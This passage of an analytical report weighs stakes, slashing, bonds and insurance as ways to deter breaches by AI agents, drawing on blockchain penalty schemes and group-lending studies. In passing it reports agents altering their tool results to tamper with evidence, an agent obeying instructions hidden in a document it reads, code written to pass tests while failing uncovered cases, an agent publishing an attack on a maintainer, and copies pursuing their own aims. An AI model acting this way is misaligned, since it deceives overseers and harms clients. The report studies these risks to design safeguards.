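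A client who gives an agent $10,000 has a legitimate interest in deterring theft, especially if thefts are hard to detect. An English court might therefore accept a $40,000 stake that an American court would cut to $10,000. Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015) notes a strong presumption in favour of terms negotiated between well-advised parties with similar bargaining power. An operator who clicked to accept a marketplace's standard terms may not fit that description.

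A court would probably look at how much of the stake the operator loses. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, includes an example in which an agent posts about $4,700 for a task worth $1,250, or 3.76 times the task's value. The agent forfeits only a third of the stake for a failure, about $1,550, which is much easier to defend as proportionate than a penalty of $4,700.

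A program can also seize a stake without going to court. The operator would then have to sue to get the money back, and an anonymous operator would have to reveal its identity to do so. But a known company that has lost $40,000 over a $10,000 breach has a strong reason to sue, and the automatic forfeiture doesn't guarantee that the marketplace would win.

### Burning the stake or paying the victim

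Paying a forfeited stake to the victim compensates her and gives her a reason to look for and report breaches. That can raise the forfeiture probability and so reduce the stake needed. If the program burns the money, she may not bother to collect evidence, or may accept a small private payment to keep quiet.

But payouts also attract false claims. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that pays a user a fixed sum when an agent breaks a registered rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside an approved list. The agent's provider deposits the money in advance. To discourage false claims, the user has to post a bond, which the provider keeps if the claim fails. In tests, the system wrongly reported a violation in 6.7% of runs where the agent had broken no rule. At that rate, the bond has to be at least 7.2% of the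 payout to make filing random claims against honest agents unprofitable.

The bond doesn't stop a user from causing a real violation and claiming the payout, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads and obeys. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues allow such claims because an agent should follow its rules whatever its users do. Paying these claims rewards people for finding security flaws, but a user can collect the fixed sum without having lost anything.

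Collusion between the claimant and the operator is a greater threat to deterrence. Suppose an operator with a $10,000 deposit steals $10,000 from the shop owner, while a confederate poses as another victim. If the confederate's claim succeeds first, the deposit goes back to the operator's side and the shop owner gets nothing. The system that Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built funds claims in the order users file them, so it could be vulnerable to this. Burning the deposit would leave the confederate with nothing to collect.

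*STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) combines burning and compensation in a design for proof-of-stake blockchains, where participants called validators post stakes for the right to approve transactions. If enough validators collude, they can sign two conflicting versions of the ledger. They might send tokens to an exchange for dollars in one version and keep the tokens in the other. Blockchains that slash validators for this usually burn the stakes, so an exchange that has already paid out the dollars gets no compensation.

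Under STAKESURE, the exchange can buy insurance backed by the validators' own stakes. It buys the insurance at an auction well before the coverage period, so that an attack can't also erase the purchase. If validators sign conflicting versions, the protocol pays a fraction γ of their slashed stakes to insurance holders and burns the rest. Deb and colleagues assume that an attack requires a third of the total stake, so they limit total coverage to γ/3 of that stake.

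Ethereum reportedly had about $33 billion staked in June 2023. If γ were 80%, the protocol could sell $8.8 billion of cover. A successful attack would cost the validators at least $11 billion in slashed stakes, of which the protocol would burn $2.2 billion.

Burning part of the slashed stake prevents attackers from recovering all of it by insuring themselves. If S is the slashed stake and the attackers hold a fraction h of the cover, they lose S(1 − γh) when all the cover is sold. Attackers who held half the cover would lose $6.6 billion. If they held all of it, they would lose $2.2 billion, or nothing if γ were 100% and none of the stake were burned. Burning more makes collusion costlier but leaves less for genuine victims.

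Deb and colleagues argue that false claims are impossible because the conflicting signatures prove the attack. But the signatures don't prove how much each insurance holder lost, and breaches by AI agents rarely leave such clear evidence. The paper is also purely theoretical.

A marketplace for AI agents could pay victims only what they had lost and burn the rest of the operator's stake. After a $10,000 theft by an operator with a $40,000 stake, the victim would receive $10,000 and the marketplace would burn $30,000. An operator colluding with a supposed victim would lose at least the $30,000, and a genuine victim would make no profit. But that $30,000 is the part of the stake a court is most likely to consider a penalty.

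### Paying only for measured losses

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a system for agents that change databases, code and cloud services. It limits payouts to losses that the parties have agreed how to measure. Before an agent acts, its operator registers what the agent may change, how to repair a mistake, which losses count and how to calculate the payout. The operator or a surety then posts a bond.

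Suppose an agent deletes too many rows from a database. The operator's software first tries to restore them from a backup. It then records how many rows are still missing and how long the database was down, and a formula converts these figures into a payout. The claimant posts a bond, and anyone who thinks the claim is false can post another to challenge it. If nobody challenges the claim in time, the claimant receives the payout.

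This depends on someone having a reason to check. A challenger wins the claimant's bond if the claim is false and loses their own if it is valid. If both bonds are $100 and checking costs $20, a challenge is worthwhile only if the claim is at least 60% likely to be false. In a simulation with inflated claims and no challengers, losses were about five times those in the normal case.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also simulated database failures and measured the harm that remained after repairs and payouts. Permission checks and repairs alone left 5,000 units of harm, compared with 2,470 under Recourse. Payouts account for 1,198 units of the reduction, and the other 1,332 came from agents carrying out fewer harmful actions. A central platform with the same payout rules did exactly as well. The argument for using a blockchain is that a platform could refuse to pay, but the simulation didn't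 test this.

A bond of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous failures, but not sixteen. Bindschaedler and colleagues also put the contracts on a test network and tried 60 actions on a local database, code repository and simulated cloud service. Recourse rejected 19 for exceeding the agent's permitted scope. The operator controlled all three environments, so the records wouldn't count as independent evidence under the system's rules. At the prices the researchers assume, the transaction fees for an undisputed claim on Ethereum would be $167, about a sixth of the $1,000 maximum payout in their database example.

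Because the payout can't exceed the measured loss, Recourse is unlikely to violate the rule against penalties. For the same reason, it can't deter a dishonest operator who expects to escape detection often enough. Recourse also excludes data leaks, reputational damage, physical harm and irreversible transfers. It wouldn't cover the shop owner's $10,000, because a backup can't restore money the agent has already sent to someone else.

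## Which breaches can be proved well enough to take a stake

Escrow, bonds and slashable deposits depend on someone establishing that there was a breach. Some breaches produce their own proof, but most of what could go wrong with the shop owner's order would leave weaker evidence.

### Violations that prove themselves

A validator on a proof-of-stake blockchain uses a secret key to sign every block it proposes and every vote, or attestation, it casts for other validators' blocks. For each position in the ledger, it may sign only one version. If it signs two, anyone who has both messages can check the signatures and see that the messages conflict, without needing testimony or evidence of what the validator intended.

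*Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (Aumasson, Kolegov and Stathopoulou, 2021) describes how Ethereum turns this evidence into a penalty. Monitoring programs called slashers look for conflicting messages and send any they find to a validator, which includes them in a block. The other validators check the evidence, and if it is valid, the protocol slashes the offender and rewards the validator that included it.

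The underlying guarantee is called accountable safety. Safety fails when a network finalises two conflicting versions of its ledger. A protocol has accountable safety if, after any such failure, at least a set number of violators can be identified and the chance of blaming an honest participant is negligible (it would require, for instance, a forged signature). On Ethereum, the violators would hold at least a third of the stake. Each version needs votes from two-thirds of the stake, so the two groups of voters must overlap by at least a third, and everyone in the overlap has cast conflicting votes.

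Validators can also do harm that this guarantee doesn't cover. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) describes a theoretical attack in which the next validator due to propose a block threatens to leave out any votes for the current block. Voters would lose part of their reward, so they abandon the current block, and the attacker can take its transactions and the profit from them. The attacker gains about €170 per block at October 2024 prices. The attack doesn't require anyone to sign conflicting messages, so nobody commits a slashable offence.

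In the autumn of 2026, the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask began withdrawing thousands of Ethereum validators after their rewards went to an unexpected address (Jones, 2026, *MetaMask Starts Ethereum Validator Exits After Staking Incident*). Sending rewards to the wrong address isn't a slashable offence.

### Ethereum's slashing record

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (Grandjean, Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2023) counted 248 slashings on Ethereum's proof-of-stake chain from its launch in December 2020 to May 15, 2023, 230 for attestations and 18 for block proposals. Validators have far more opportunities to violate the attestation rules, because they attest every 6.4 minutes but at that time proposed a block only about once every two and a half months. The network identified 81% of the violations within about two minutes.

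The total has since more than doubled. Rated's *Slashings*, a dashboard with data into 2026, lists 573 slashed validator keys in 151 "discrete slashing events". Rated's *Summary Statistics* defines these events as days with recorded slashings. Operators with more than 5,000 keys accounted for 243 of the slashings, and people staking alone accounted for 227. Slashing is still rare, since Ethereum had about 1.2 million active validators in September 2025.

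There appears to be no complete breakdown of these cases into errors and attacks, but most incidents were due to operator problems rather than deliberate attacks, according to a CoinDesk report republished by cryptonewz (2025). The staking company Everstake attributes 75 slashings at the firm Staked to a software bug and 11 at RockLogic to duplicated keys. On September 10, 2025, the network slashed 39 Ankr validators. SSV Network's *slashing post mortem september 2025* (2025) reports that Ankr had mistakenly started a second instance of its validators during maintenance. These three mistakes account for 125 of the 573 slashings. Another large incident, in November 2023, affected nearly 100 validators, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*.

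In one common accident, an operator runs a second copy of a validator as a backup to avoid going offline, and the two copies sign different messages with the same key. Aumasson and colleagues expected such accidents to disappear as operators adopted software that records what each key has signed, though they warned that this protection fails when two copies keep separate records. Such accidents were still happening four years later.

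A conflicting pair of signatures is therefore excellent evidence of what a key signed, but poor evidence that its holder was dishonest. Ethereum limits losses from accidents by keeping the penalty for isolated violations small. One validator in the September 2025 incident had 2,020 ether staked and lost about 0.3, or roughly $1,300. The penalty can be much larger if many validators commit violations together. The record can't be used to count the attacks that the threat of slashing has deterred, because they leave no evidence.

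### What other networks penalise

Most large proof-of-stake networks penalise the same few actions. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) examines staked networks among the 100 largest blockchains, plus some smaller ones. It divides the penalised behaviour into harmful acts, such as signing two blocks for the same position in the chain, and failures to take part, such as going offline.

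Of the 75 networks that take a percentage of the stake for double-signing, 63 take between 4% and 6%. Of the 79 with a percentage penalty for downtime, 65 take 0.25% or less. The difference makes sense because double-signing could be part of an attack, whereas an outage is more likely to be innocent and one offline validator does little damage. But on three-fifths of the networks with a clear dollar figure, double-signing costs a validator with the minimum stake about $52 or less.

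None of these triggers depends on intent. Alston and colleagues argue that punishing only malicious acts would miss more attackers and penalize more honest operators, because attackers hide their motives and honest errors can look like attacks.

On most networks, the protocol detects the violation and applies the penalty automatically. Some add a second penalty that depends on how many other validators misbehaved at about the same time. Few networks rely on people to judge violations. On the Q network, members called root nodes can propose a slashing and decide its size under a written constitution. Many of them have disclosed their identities. Cardano has no automated penalties. Solana has relied on its community to agree on a penalty and restart the network. It had never slashed a validator when Helius, a company that serves Solana developers, described this arrangement.

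### From forbidden payments to hidden disloyalty

AI agents do much more varied work than validators, so the evidence of a breach varies more too. A payment to a forbidden address is the easiest breach to prove. Suppose the operator promises that the agent will pay only wholesalers on an approved list. If the agent pays anyone else on a public blockchain, the ledger shows the sender, the recipient and the amount. The shop owner also needs a record, made in advance, of the approved list and the agent's wallet. She doesn't need to show whether the agent was dishonest, confused or tricked.

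In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that a payment cap could have identified this breach without any finding about intent. But a list of approved addresses can't be used to detect later transfers, and an approved wholesaler could pass the money back to the operator.

A missed deadline is harder to prove because the client has to show that something didn't happen. If the agent must submit its work to a program on a blockchain, the program can check whether anything arrived in time. For a delivery of espresso machines, someone has to trust the carrier's tracking record. Even if the record shows that the delivery was late, the shop owner may have given the wrong address or customs may have held the crate. The terms could allow no excuses, as blockchains do when validators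 go offline, but this is fair only if the penalty is small.

Poor work can be proved only against a standard. If the order specified six machines of a particular model that run on 230 volts, an inspector could prove a breach from the labels, but two experts might disagree about whether a supplier had delivered "good machines for a small café". Software is often easier to judge because both sides can agree on tests beforehand and anyone can rerun them, though an agent can still write code that passes the tests and fails in cases they don't cover.

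Concealed disloyalty is the hardest to prove. Suppose the agent buys from an approved wholesaler at 10% above the going rate because the wholesaler secretly pays the operator a commission. The machines arrive on time and work, and every step in the agent's log is permitted. A record of the secret payment would prove the disloyalty, but the wholesaler and the operator have good reason to hide it. One expensive order proves nothing, because the agent might have preferred a reliable seller. Fifty orders to the same expensive seller would be much stronger evidence, but no single client sees all fifty. Alston and colleagues expect this problem with AI agents generally, because it is often hard to tell afterwards whether an agent broke a rule or used its discretion properly.

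The client can make disloyalty easier to prove by giving the agent less discretion. She could require it to collect three quotes, keep them as evidence, and accept the cheapest. But then the agent commits a breach if it rejects the cheapest quote, even when that quote comes from an obvious fraudster.

### Verifiable Agent Insurance, step by step

Verifiable Agent Insurance, the system by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues whose payouts and claim bonds the previous section described, handles only rules that a program can test. It would work as follows for the shop owner's deal.

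1. The operator writes a promise as a testable rule, for example that every payment goes to a seller on a list and stays below a cap. It registers hashes of the rule and the list on a blockchain. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so the operator can't quietly rewrite the promise later.
2. The operator deposits a reserve that covers at least one payout. In the paper's example the reserve is 1 ether and the payout 0.1, so it can fund ten claims from all of the operator's clients combined.
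3. As the agent works, recording software logs each action it takes through an outside tool, such as a payment service, along with the reported result and any permission the client gave. After each entry, the software sends the client a signed hash of the log so far. It also posts hashes on the blockchain at intervals. The operator keeps the log itself, which may contain private data.
4. A client who suspects a breach files a challenge and posts a bond. The payout is set aside from the reserve if there is enough money in it, and the operator has three days to give the log to an independent verifier.
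5. The verifier compares the log with the hashes and runs the rule on it. If the log is missing or has been altered, the client wins by default.
6. If the client wins, she receives the payout and gets her bond back. If not, the payout returns to the reserve.

Winning by default matters because otherwise an operator could escape a penalty by destroying the log. The agent may also interfere with the evidence. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisation METR into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered the results their tools returned.

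The researchers filed 16 test challenges on the Base blockchain. In two of them, the operator had deleted a forbidden action from the log before posting the first hash. The client who had kept a signed hash won, while the other client lost.

### How many breaches the system detects

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues also tested the rules on three sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo contains attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. In τ³-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop, and in ClawsBench they do office work. For the last two, the researchers then changed the agents' software to record more information in a structured form, such as the client's approval of a specific action.

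| Tasks | Runs with a breach | Detected with original records | Detected with better records | False alarms with original records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 93% | not tested | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 18% | 60% | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 38% | 38% | 3 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 64% | 80% | 20 of 298 |

The overall figures depend heavily on AgentDojo, where the researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the rules. For example, one rule banned messages containing a particular phishing link. The customer-service results are probably a better guide to ordinary work.

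Missed breaches lower p, the forfeiture probability, which raises the stake needed. Suppose a breach is worth $1,000, the operator has no reputation to lose, and every client whose agent commits a breach files a claim. The stake then has to be about $5,600 at the 18% detection rate, or about $1,700 with better records. These figures may be too low for a dishonest operator, who could choose breaches that the rules don't cover.

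Most of the false alarms occurred because the agent had permission that the system couldn't read. In one case a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the message, but the system reported a violation because the address wasn't on the structured list of recipients. Other rules were too literal. One promise required the agent to read a document before sharing it outside the company, even though the user had named the file and asked the agent to share it.

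The system also depends on the operator installing the recording software correctly, the agent being unable to bypass it, and the verifier being honest. An operator who plans to steal the shop owner's $10,000 could violate the first condition by making the payment through a program that isn't recorded. The system is therefore better suited to honest operators with unreliable agents than to dishonest ones.

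If an agent runs a general-purpose computer command, even a complete log shows the command but not necessarily which files it deleted. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues considered nine real incidents and found that a suitable rule could have identified at least part of the misconduct in most of them, though often only if better records had been kept. The exception was an agent that published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The log could show what the agent published, but no simple test could determine whether it was defamatory.

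### What false verdicts cost honest operators

A false verdict takes money from an operator whose agent kept to the terms. Suppose the operator in the shop owner's deal posts a $10,000 stake, and false verdicts take the stake in 2% of deals where the agent kept to the terms. The operator's expected loss is $200 per deal, which is its entire fee. If carrying the stake also costs $200, as in the earlier example, an honest operator loses an average of $200 per deal and will leave the market.

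A 2% rate of wrongful forfeiture doesn't require an especially bad judge. It results if clients dispute one in ten properly completed jobs and the judge wrongly sides with them in one in five of those disputes. Clients who learn that false claims often succeed will file more of them.

False verdicts also weaken deterrence, because the operator may lose the stake either way. If f is the chance that an honest agent forfeits its stake, and the operator has no reputation to lose, the deterrence condition becomes

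(p − f)S ≥ G.

With a gain of $1,000 and p at 25%, increasing f from 0 to 2% raises the required stake from $4,000 to about $4,350. If p and f are equal, no stake of any size deters a breach.

A marketplace can often detect more breaches by accepting weaker evidence, but it will also reach more false verdicts. Suppose strict rules of evidence catch 25% of breaches (p) and never penalize an honest operator, while looser rules catch 50% but wrongly penalize honest operators on 2% of jobs (f). For the same $1,000 gain, the looser rules reduce the required stake from $4,000 to about $2,080. At a carrying cost of 2%, an honest operator saves about $38 a job on the smaller stake but expects to lose about $42 to false verdicts, so the looser rules leave it slightly worse off.

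Unreliable verdicts also invite extortion. If a false claim against a $10,000 stake has a one-in-five chance of success, the operator expects to lose $2,000 once a client files it. A client could demand $1,000 not to file, and the operator would save money by paying. The claim bond has to be at least $2,500 to make such a claim unprofitable for a client who would receive the whole stake. But a genuine victim who has lost $10,000 must then also post $2,500 to have her case heard.

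Ethereum doesn't need a claim bond, because validators can reject bad evidence by checking signatures. Aumasson and colleagues note that submitting invalid evidence carries no penalty. But they see a risk that someone might trick an honest validator into a real violation, for example by causing it to switch to a backup without the usual protection, and then collect the reward for reporting it.

### Paying the judge and keeping the judge honest

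Checking two signatures takes almost no time or money, but someone has to spend time deciding whether six espresso machines match an order. How that judge is chosen and paid can affect the verdict. A judge who earns a share of each forfeited stake has a reason to find breaches that didn't happen. If the operator chooses and pays the judge, the judge has a reason to overlook real breaches. Under ERC-8183 the client chooses the evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to find breaches that didn't happen.

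Paying the judge a fixed fee whatever the verdict avoids rewarding either outcome, especially if both sides have to agree on the judge. The loser can reimburse the winner for the fee. But a $50 fee that is reasonable for a $10,000 order would be far too high for a typical x402 payment of 32 cents. Disputes that small need an automated judge or none. In the Base tests, filing a claim and recording the verdict together cost less than a cent in transaction fees.

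Bribery is a more serious threat than a biased fee. An operator who is about to lose a $10,000 stake would pay a judge almost that much for a favourable verdict. The judge could post a stake too, but it would have to meet the same deterrence condition. If one bribe in four is discovered and the judge has no reputation to lose, the judge's stake has to be about $40,000. Someone also has to prove that the judge was corrupt, which is hard to do when the dispute is about whether the machines are good enough for a small café, because a bribed verdict looks just like an honest difference of opinion.

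Testable rules make a corrupt verdict easier to expose. In Verifiable Agent Insurance, the same log and rule always give the same result, so anyone with access to both can check the verifier's decision. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest that operators could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that the check was run correctly while keeping the log private. The proof would remove the need to trust a verifier, but it wouldn't show that the log was complete.

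Disputes about quality will still need judgment, and a panel of judges can reduce mistakes if its members err independently. If each of three judges is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A panel helps much less if its judges share blind spots, as AI judges may well do. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues used the majority view of three language models from different companies to label breaches in their office-work tests. In a sample of 30 runs, two human reviewers agreed on five breaches after discussing their differences, but the models had found only one of the five.

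## Whether one stake can discipline many copies

An operator that runs a thousand copies of an agent could post a separate stake for each. Putting one stake behind all of them would be much cheaper, and a simple argument suggests that it would work just as well:

1. If anyone proves a breach by any copy, the operator forfeits the whole stake.
2. All the copies have the same interest in keeping the stake, because one operator makes their decisions or because they pursue the same goals.
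3. A copy that considers a breach therefore has to weigh its own small gain against the entire stake, so the full amount deters every copy.

This is right about a copy that breaches alone, but it fails when many copies breach together.

### One stake behind a thousand copies

From here on, this report uses its own example with invented figures. An operator posts a single $100,000 stake to cover all copies of its agent. Each copy can gain $500 from a breach, and the operator keeps the gain even if someone proves the breach. Each breach has a 1% chance, q, of being proved, independently of the others. The operator has no reputation to lose.

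A single breach gains the operator $500 but carries a 1% chance of forfeiting the $100,000 stake. The expected forfeiture is $1,000, so the operator loses $500 on average.

If N copies breach together, the operator keeps the stake only if nobody proves any of the N breaches, which has a probability of 0.99^N. The expected profit is

500N − 100,000(1 − 0.99^N).

| Copies that breach | Total gain | Chance of forfeiture | Expected profit |
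|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 1% | −$500 |
| 10 | $5,000 | 10% | −$4,560 |
| 70 | $35,000 | 51% | −$15,500 |
| 160 | $80,000 | 80% | $28 |
| 200 | $100,000 | 87% | $13,400 |
| 1,000 | $500,000 | almost 100% | $400,000 |

The operator can lose the $100,000 stake only once, however many copies take part. Up to about 70 copies, each additional breach adds more to the expected loss than the $500 it brings in. Beyond that, the operator will probably lose the stake anyway, so another breach adds less than $500 to the expected loss. At about 160 copies, the whole attack becomes profitable.

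A larger shared stake would deter the attack. For 1,000 copies, it would have to be about $500,000, the total they could steal, because someone will almost certainly prove at least one of the thousand breaches. If each copy posted its own stake, the single-agent condition would require $50,000 per copy, or $50 million altogether. At a carrying cost of 2%, an honest operator would pay $10 a job for the shared stake and $1,000 a job for separate stakes, which is twice what a copy could steal.

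Sharing a stake saves so much only because q is so low. It raises the chance of forfeiture from 1% for one copy to nearly 100% for the group, and that hundredfold increase accounts for the whole saving. If a single breach is already likely to be proved, sharing saves little. The example in *AgentCity* uses an 80.5% chance of detection, at which separate stakes would total only about 24% more than a shared one. That proposal requires each identity to post a separate deposit of 10% of the overall project's value. An attacker with ten fake identities therefore has to lock up the project's full value, but so does an honest operator who divides the work among ten registered copies.

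### Breaches that escape together

The rule that any proved breach forfeits the whole stake is hard on honest operators. Suppose one properly completed job in 10,000 leads to a false verdict. An operator with 1,000 copies doing one job each then has a 9.5% chance of losing the $500,000 stake, an expected loss of about $48 a job. With separate stakes, a false verdict would take only $50,000, an expected loss of $5 a job. The shared stake is still much cheaper overall, but a court might well refuse to let a marketplace keep $500,000 over a $500 theft.

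A more serious difficulty is that the chances of proving each copy's breach may not be independent. Copies share the same flaws, so they are likely to breach in the same way. If the marketplace's checks can't detect that kind of breach, they will miss it in every copy that commits it. In the customer-service tests of Verifiable Agent Insurance, better records more than tripled the detection rate, which suggests that many breaches had been missed because of their type rather than by chance.

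In the extreme case, someone proves all the breaches or none of them. A thousand copies are then no more likely to lose the stake than one copy, and together they can gain $500,000 at a 1% risk of losing it. To deter them, the shared stake has to be $50 million, the same as the separate stakes combined.

Most cases would fall in between. Suppose there is some chance that the checks can't detect the method at all, and that otherwise each breach has an independent chance of being proven. If the average chance of proof stays at 1%, the stake needed for 1,000 copies is as follows.

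| Chance that the checks can't see the method | Shared stake needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 |
| 50% | $1 million |
| 90% | $5 million |
| 99% | $50 million |

An operator who plans a theft can look for a method that the checks miss, so the lower rows are more realistic for deliberate attacks. Independence is a better assumption for copies that make scattered mistakes.

*Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026), which concerns blockchain deposits that cover several services at once, treats software faults shared by many participants as a separate risk from deliberate attacks. Deposits large enough to make an attack unprofitable may still be vulnerable to a shared fault, and participants whose faults are unrelated may still find it profitable to attack together.

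### Copies with aims of their own

The assumption that all copies have the same interest in the stake is most reliable when one operator decides what they do, because that operator bears the whole loss, and less reliable when the copies make their own decisions. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether these are one agent or eighteen. They note that a cluster of AI systems may have identical goals, competing goals or a mixture. Copies that start out identical can diverge as they receive different tasks and build up different memories, and an outsider could redirect one of them with hidden instructions.

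Suppose a copy has its own aims and cares only about its own thousandth of the $100,000 stake, which is $100. A 1% risk of losing that share is an expected loss of $1, compared with a gain of $500. To deter this copy, its share would have to be $50,000 and the shared stake $50 million, so sharing would again save nothing. This also assumes that the copy minds losing money at all, which is a separate question.

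To discipline copies, Arbel and colleagues would rely on the AI-run companies they propose. Each company's human owner gives a managing AI a digital certificate to act for the company, and the manager gives other AI systems limited permissions. A manager that needs the company's money and computing power for its own goals has reason to test new subagents, audit them and limit their spending. Companies whose managers do this badly will tend to run out of resources and disappear.

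This arrangement concentrates the loss on a manager that can do something about it, whereas a shared stake spreads the loss over a thousand copies that may have no control over each other. But nobody has tested the prediction that such companies would develop this way. A subagent with permission to spend $500 could still steal the $500, and it may take many failures before the badly run companies disappear.

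### Whether shared losses make members monitor one another

A shared stake might work better if the copies watched each other. Lenders have tried something similar with borrowers without collateral. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, discusses the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which lent to groups of about five farmers who were responsible for each other's loans. No member could borrow again while another member's loan was outstanding. About 2% of the bank's loans defaulted, compared with 60% to 70% at some other lenders.

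Stiglitz's explanation is that neighbours can see how a borrower uses the money and the bank can't. In his model, two neighbours each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The risky project fails more often but pays more if it succeeds, and since a borrower whose project fails repays nothing, the lender bears much of the risk. The lender therefore keeps loans small enough that borrowers prefer the safe project. If each borrower must also pay part of the other's debt when the other defaults, the risky project becomes less attractive to the pair. The lender can then offer larger loans, and Stiglitz proves that, when the shared liability is small, the larger loans help the borrowers more than the added risk harms them.

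The proof assumes that neighbours can monitor each other for free and that they choose their projects jointly. Stiglitz expected monitoring to be weaker in large groups, because each member would rather leave it to others and would lose very little from one default. In the worked example, if five copies shared the $100,000 stake equally, preventing another copy's breach would save each of them $200 on average, which is 1% of a $20,000 share. With 1,000 copies, it would save each of them $1.

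A copy also has reason to keep quiet about a past theft, because reporting it would forfeit the copy's own share. Stiglitz avoids this problem by assuming a report comes early enough for the lender to take over the project. A marketplace could reduce the forfeiture when one copy reports another, but an operator could then steal with one copy, report the theft with a second and pay the lower penalty.

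Experiments in the Philippines suggest that shared liability increases monitoring but may not improve repayment. *Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) reports two randomised trials with the Green Bank of Caraga. In one, the bank removed shared liability from 80 of its 169 lending centres on Leyte but kept the weekly group meetings. Borrowers monitored each other's loans less, yet defaults didn't rise over the next three years. In the other, the bank randomly assigned 124 villages to group liability, individual liability or a switch from group to individual liability after the first loan. Repayment didn't differ significantly among the three.

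Shared liability may also have driven borrowers away. The research network J-PAL reports that existing centres were 37% less likely to dissolve after the switch to individual liability. In the new villages, though, loan officers were reluctant to open groups without shared liability.

Giné and Karlan suggest that social ties alone may have led members to help each other repay. In the first trial, borrowers with weaker ties were more likely to have trouble repaying after shared liability ended. Copies that exist for a few minutes have no such ties, so a shared stake might affect them more than it affected the bank's customers. But even in small groups of neighbours, a lender can't count on shared losses to improve repayment, and each member of a group of 1,000 copies has far less reason to monitor the others.

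### After the stake is gone

Shared liability can also cause defaults. If a group can't cover its members' debts, the lender will refuse further loans to all of them, so a member who could have repaid has less reason to. Giné and Karlan describe evidence from an episode in which a Muslim organisation's fatwa forced Muslim borrowers to default. About 80% of credit groups then repaid either everything or nothing. Only 20% of neighbourhoods did, which suggests that shared liability was responsible and not just local pressure.

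Copies are in a similar position after forfeiture. Suppose the 1,000 copies in the worked example share a $100,000 stake and breach one at a time. On average, it takes 100 breaches before someone proves one. By then the operator has gained $50,000, and it forfeits the $100,000 stake. If the marketplace then stops the other 900 copies, the operator has a net loss of $50,000. If those copies keep working with no stake, they can take another $450,000.

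Forfeiting only part of the stake each time leaves some to deter later cheating, but the amount left shrinks. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) examines this problem in networks where providers run AI models for clients, and the network checks a random sample of the work by repeating it. If a provider forfeits a fixed percentage of its stake each time, every penalty is smaller than the last, while the saving from cheating stays the same. A percentage that deters cheating in the first round can therefore be too low later, and one stake may have to cover between 10,000 and a million queries.

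If the stake in the worked example is $1 million and each proved breach forfeits 10% of what remains, the first breach has an expected penalty of $1,000, twice the gain. After seven proved breaches, about $478,000 is left and the expected penalty is $478, so each further breach is profitable.

### Polkadot's rule for repeated offences

*Slashing across eras with NPoS*, by Burdges, Habermeier and Cevallos, describes how Polkadot, a proof-of-stake blockchain, penalises a second offence by someone who has already lost money for the first. Polkadot divides time into periods called eras. Nominators back validators with their own money, and lose some of it if a validator they have backed commits an offence.

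If one validator commits several offences in an era, the nominator pays only for the most serious. This is because a validator may commit more than one before the network registers the first, so adding the penalties would make the total depend on luck. If a nominator backs several validators that offend in the same era, the penalties add up, since a different part of the stake backs each validator.

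Under the rule, a nominator penalised in several eras loses the largest era's total instead of the sum. The same money may have backed one validator in one era and another in the next, so the sum could exceed everything the nominator had at stake. Suppose a nominator's $100,000 backs validators whose offences carry penalties of 10%, 30% and 20% in three successive eras, and all three offences are discovered at the end. The nominator loses $30,000 instead of the $60,000 sum.

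By itself, this rule would remove the deterrent to further offences, because after a 30% penalty, any later offence worth 30% or less would add no penalty. The design therefore groups eras into slashing spans. A span ends with the era in which the network detects an offence, and penalties from different spans add up. If the nominator in the example returns and backs a validator that commits another 20% offence, it loses a further 20% of whatever it then has at stake. Burdges and colleagues prove that any rule of this kind must start a new span after a detected offence. Otherwise someone could plan a series of violations and pay only a fraction of the intended penalties.

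Offences committed before the first detection still cost no more than the worst era's total. This is a reasonable compromise for validators, which the network removes as soon as it penalises them. It would be a poor rule for AI agents, because a thousand copies could all commit breaches before anyone detects the first. Forfeiting the entire stake for one breach has the same problem, because further breaches add nothing to the penalty.

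### Restaking and the danger of cascades

The closest precedent for one stake behind many copies is restaking, in which a blockchain validator pledges the same deposit to several services. One might be a bridge, which moves assets between blockchains, and another an oracle network, which brings in outside data. Each service can slash the deposit if the validator breaks that service's rules. Bar-Zur and Eyal (2025) report in *Elastic Restaking Networks* that restaking networks held more than $20 billion in 2025, and point out that validators can misbehave on several services at once and still lose their stake only once.

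*Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) sets out when such a network is secure. Attacking a service requires validators who hold a certain fraction of the stake behind it, such as a third. A group of validators can profit from an attack if it holds enough of the stake behind every service it targets and would gain more in total than its combined stake. The network is secure if no group can profit from attacking any set of services. In one insecure example, three validators attack four services, losing three units of stake but gaining four.

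If a single operator always forfeits the stake after a breach, the condition is that exposure must not exceed the stake. A $100,000 stake would cover 200 copies that could each gain $500. In the worked example, the attack already pays at 160 copies because there is a 20% chance that nobody proves any of the breaches.

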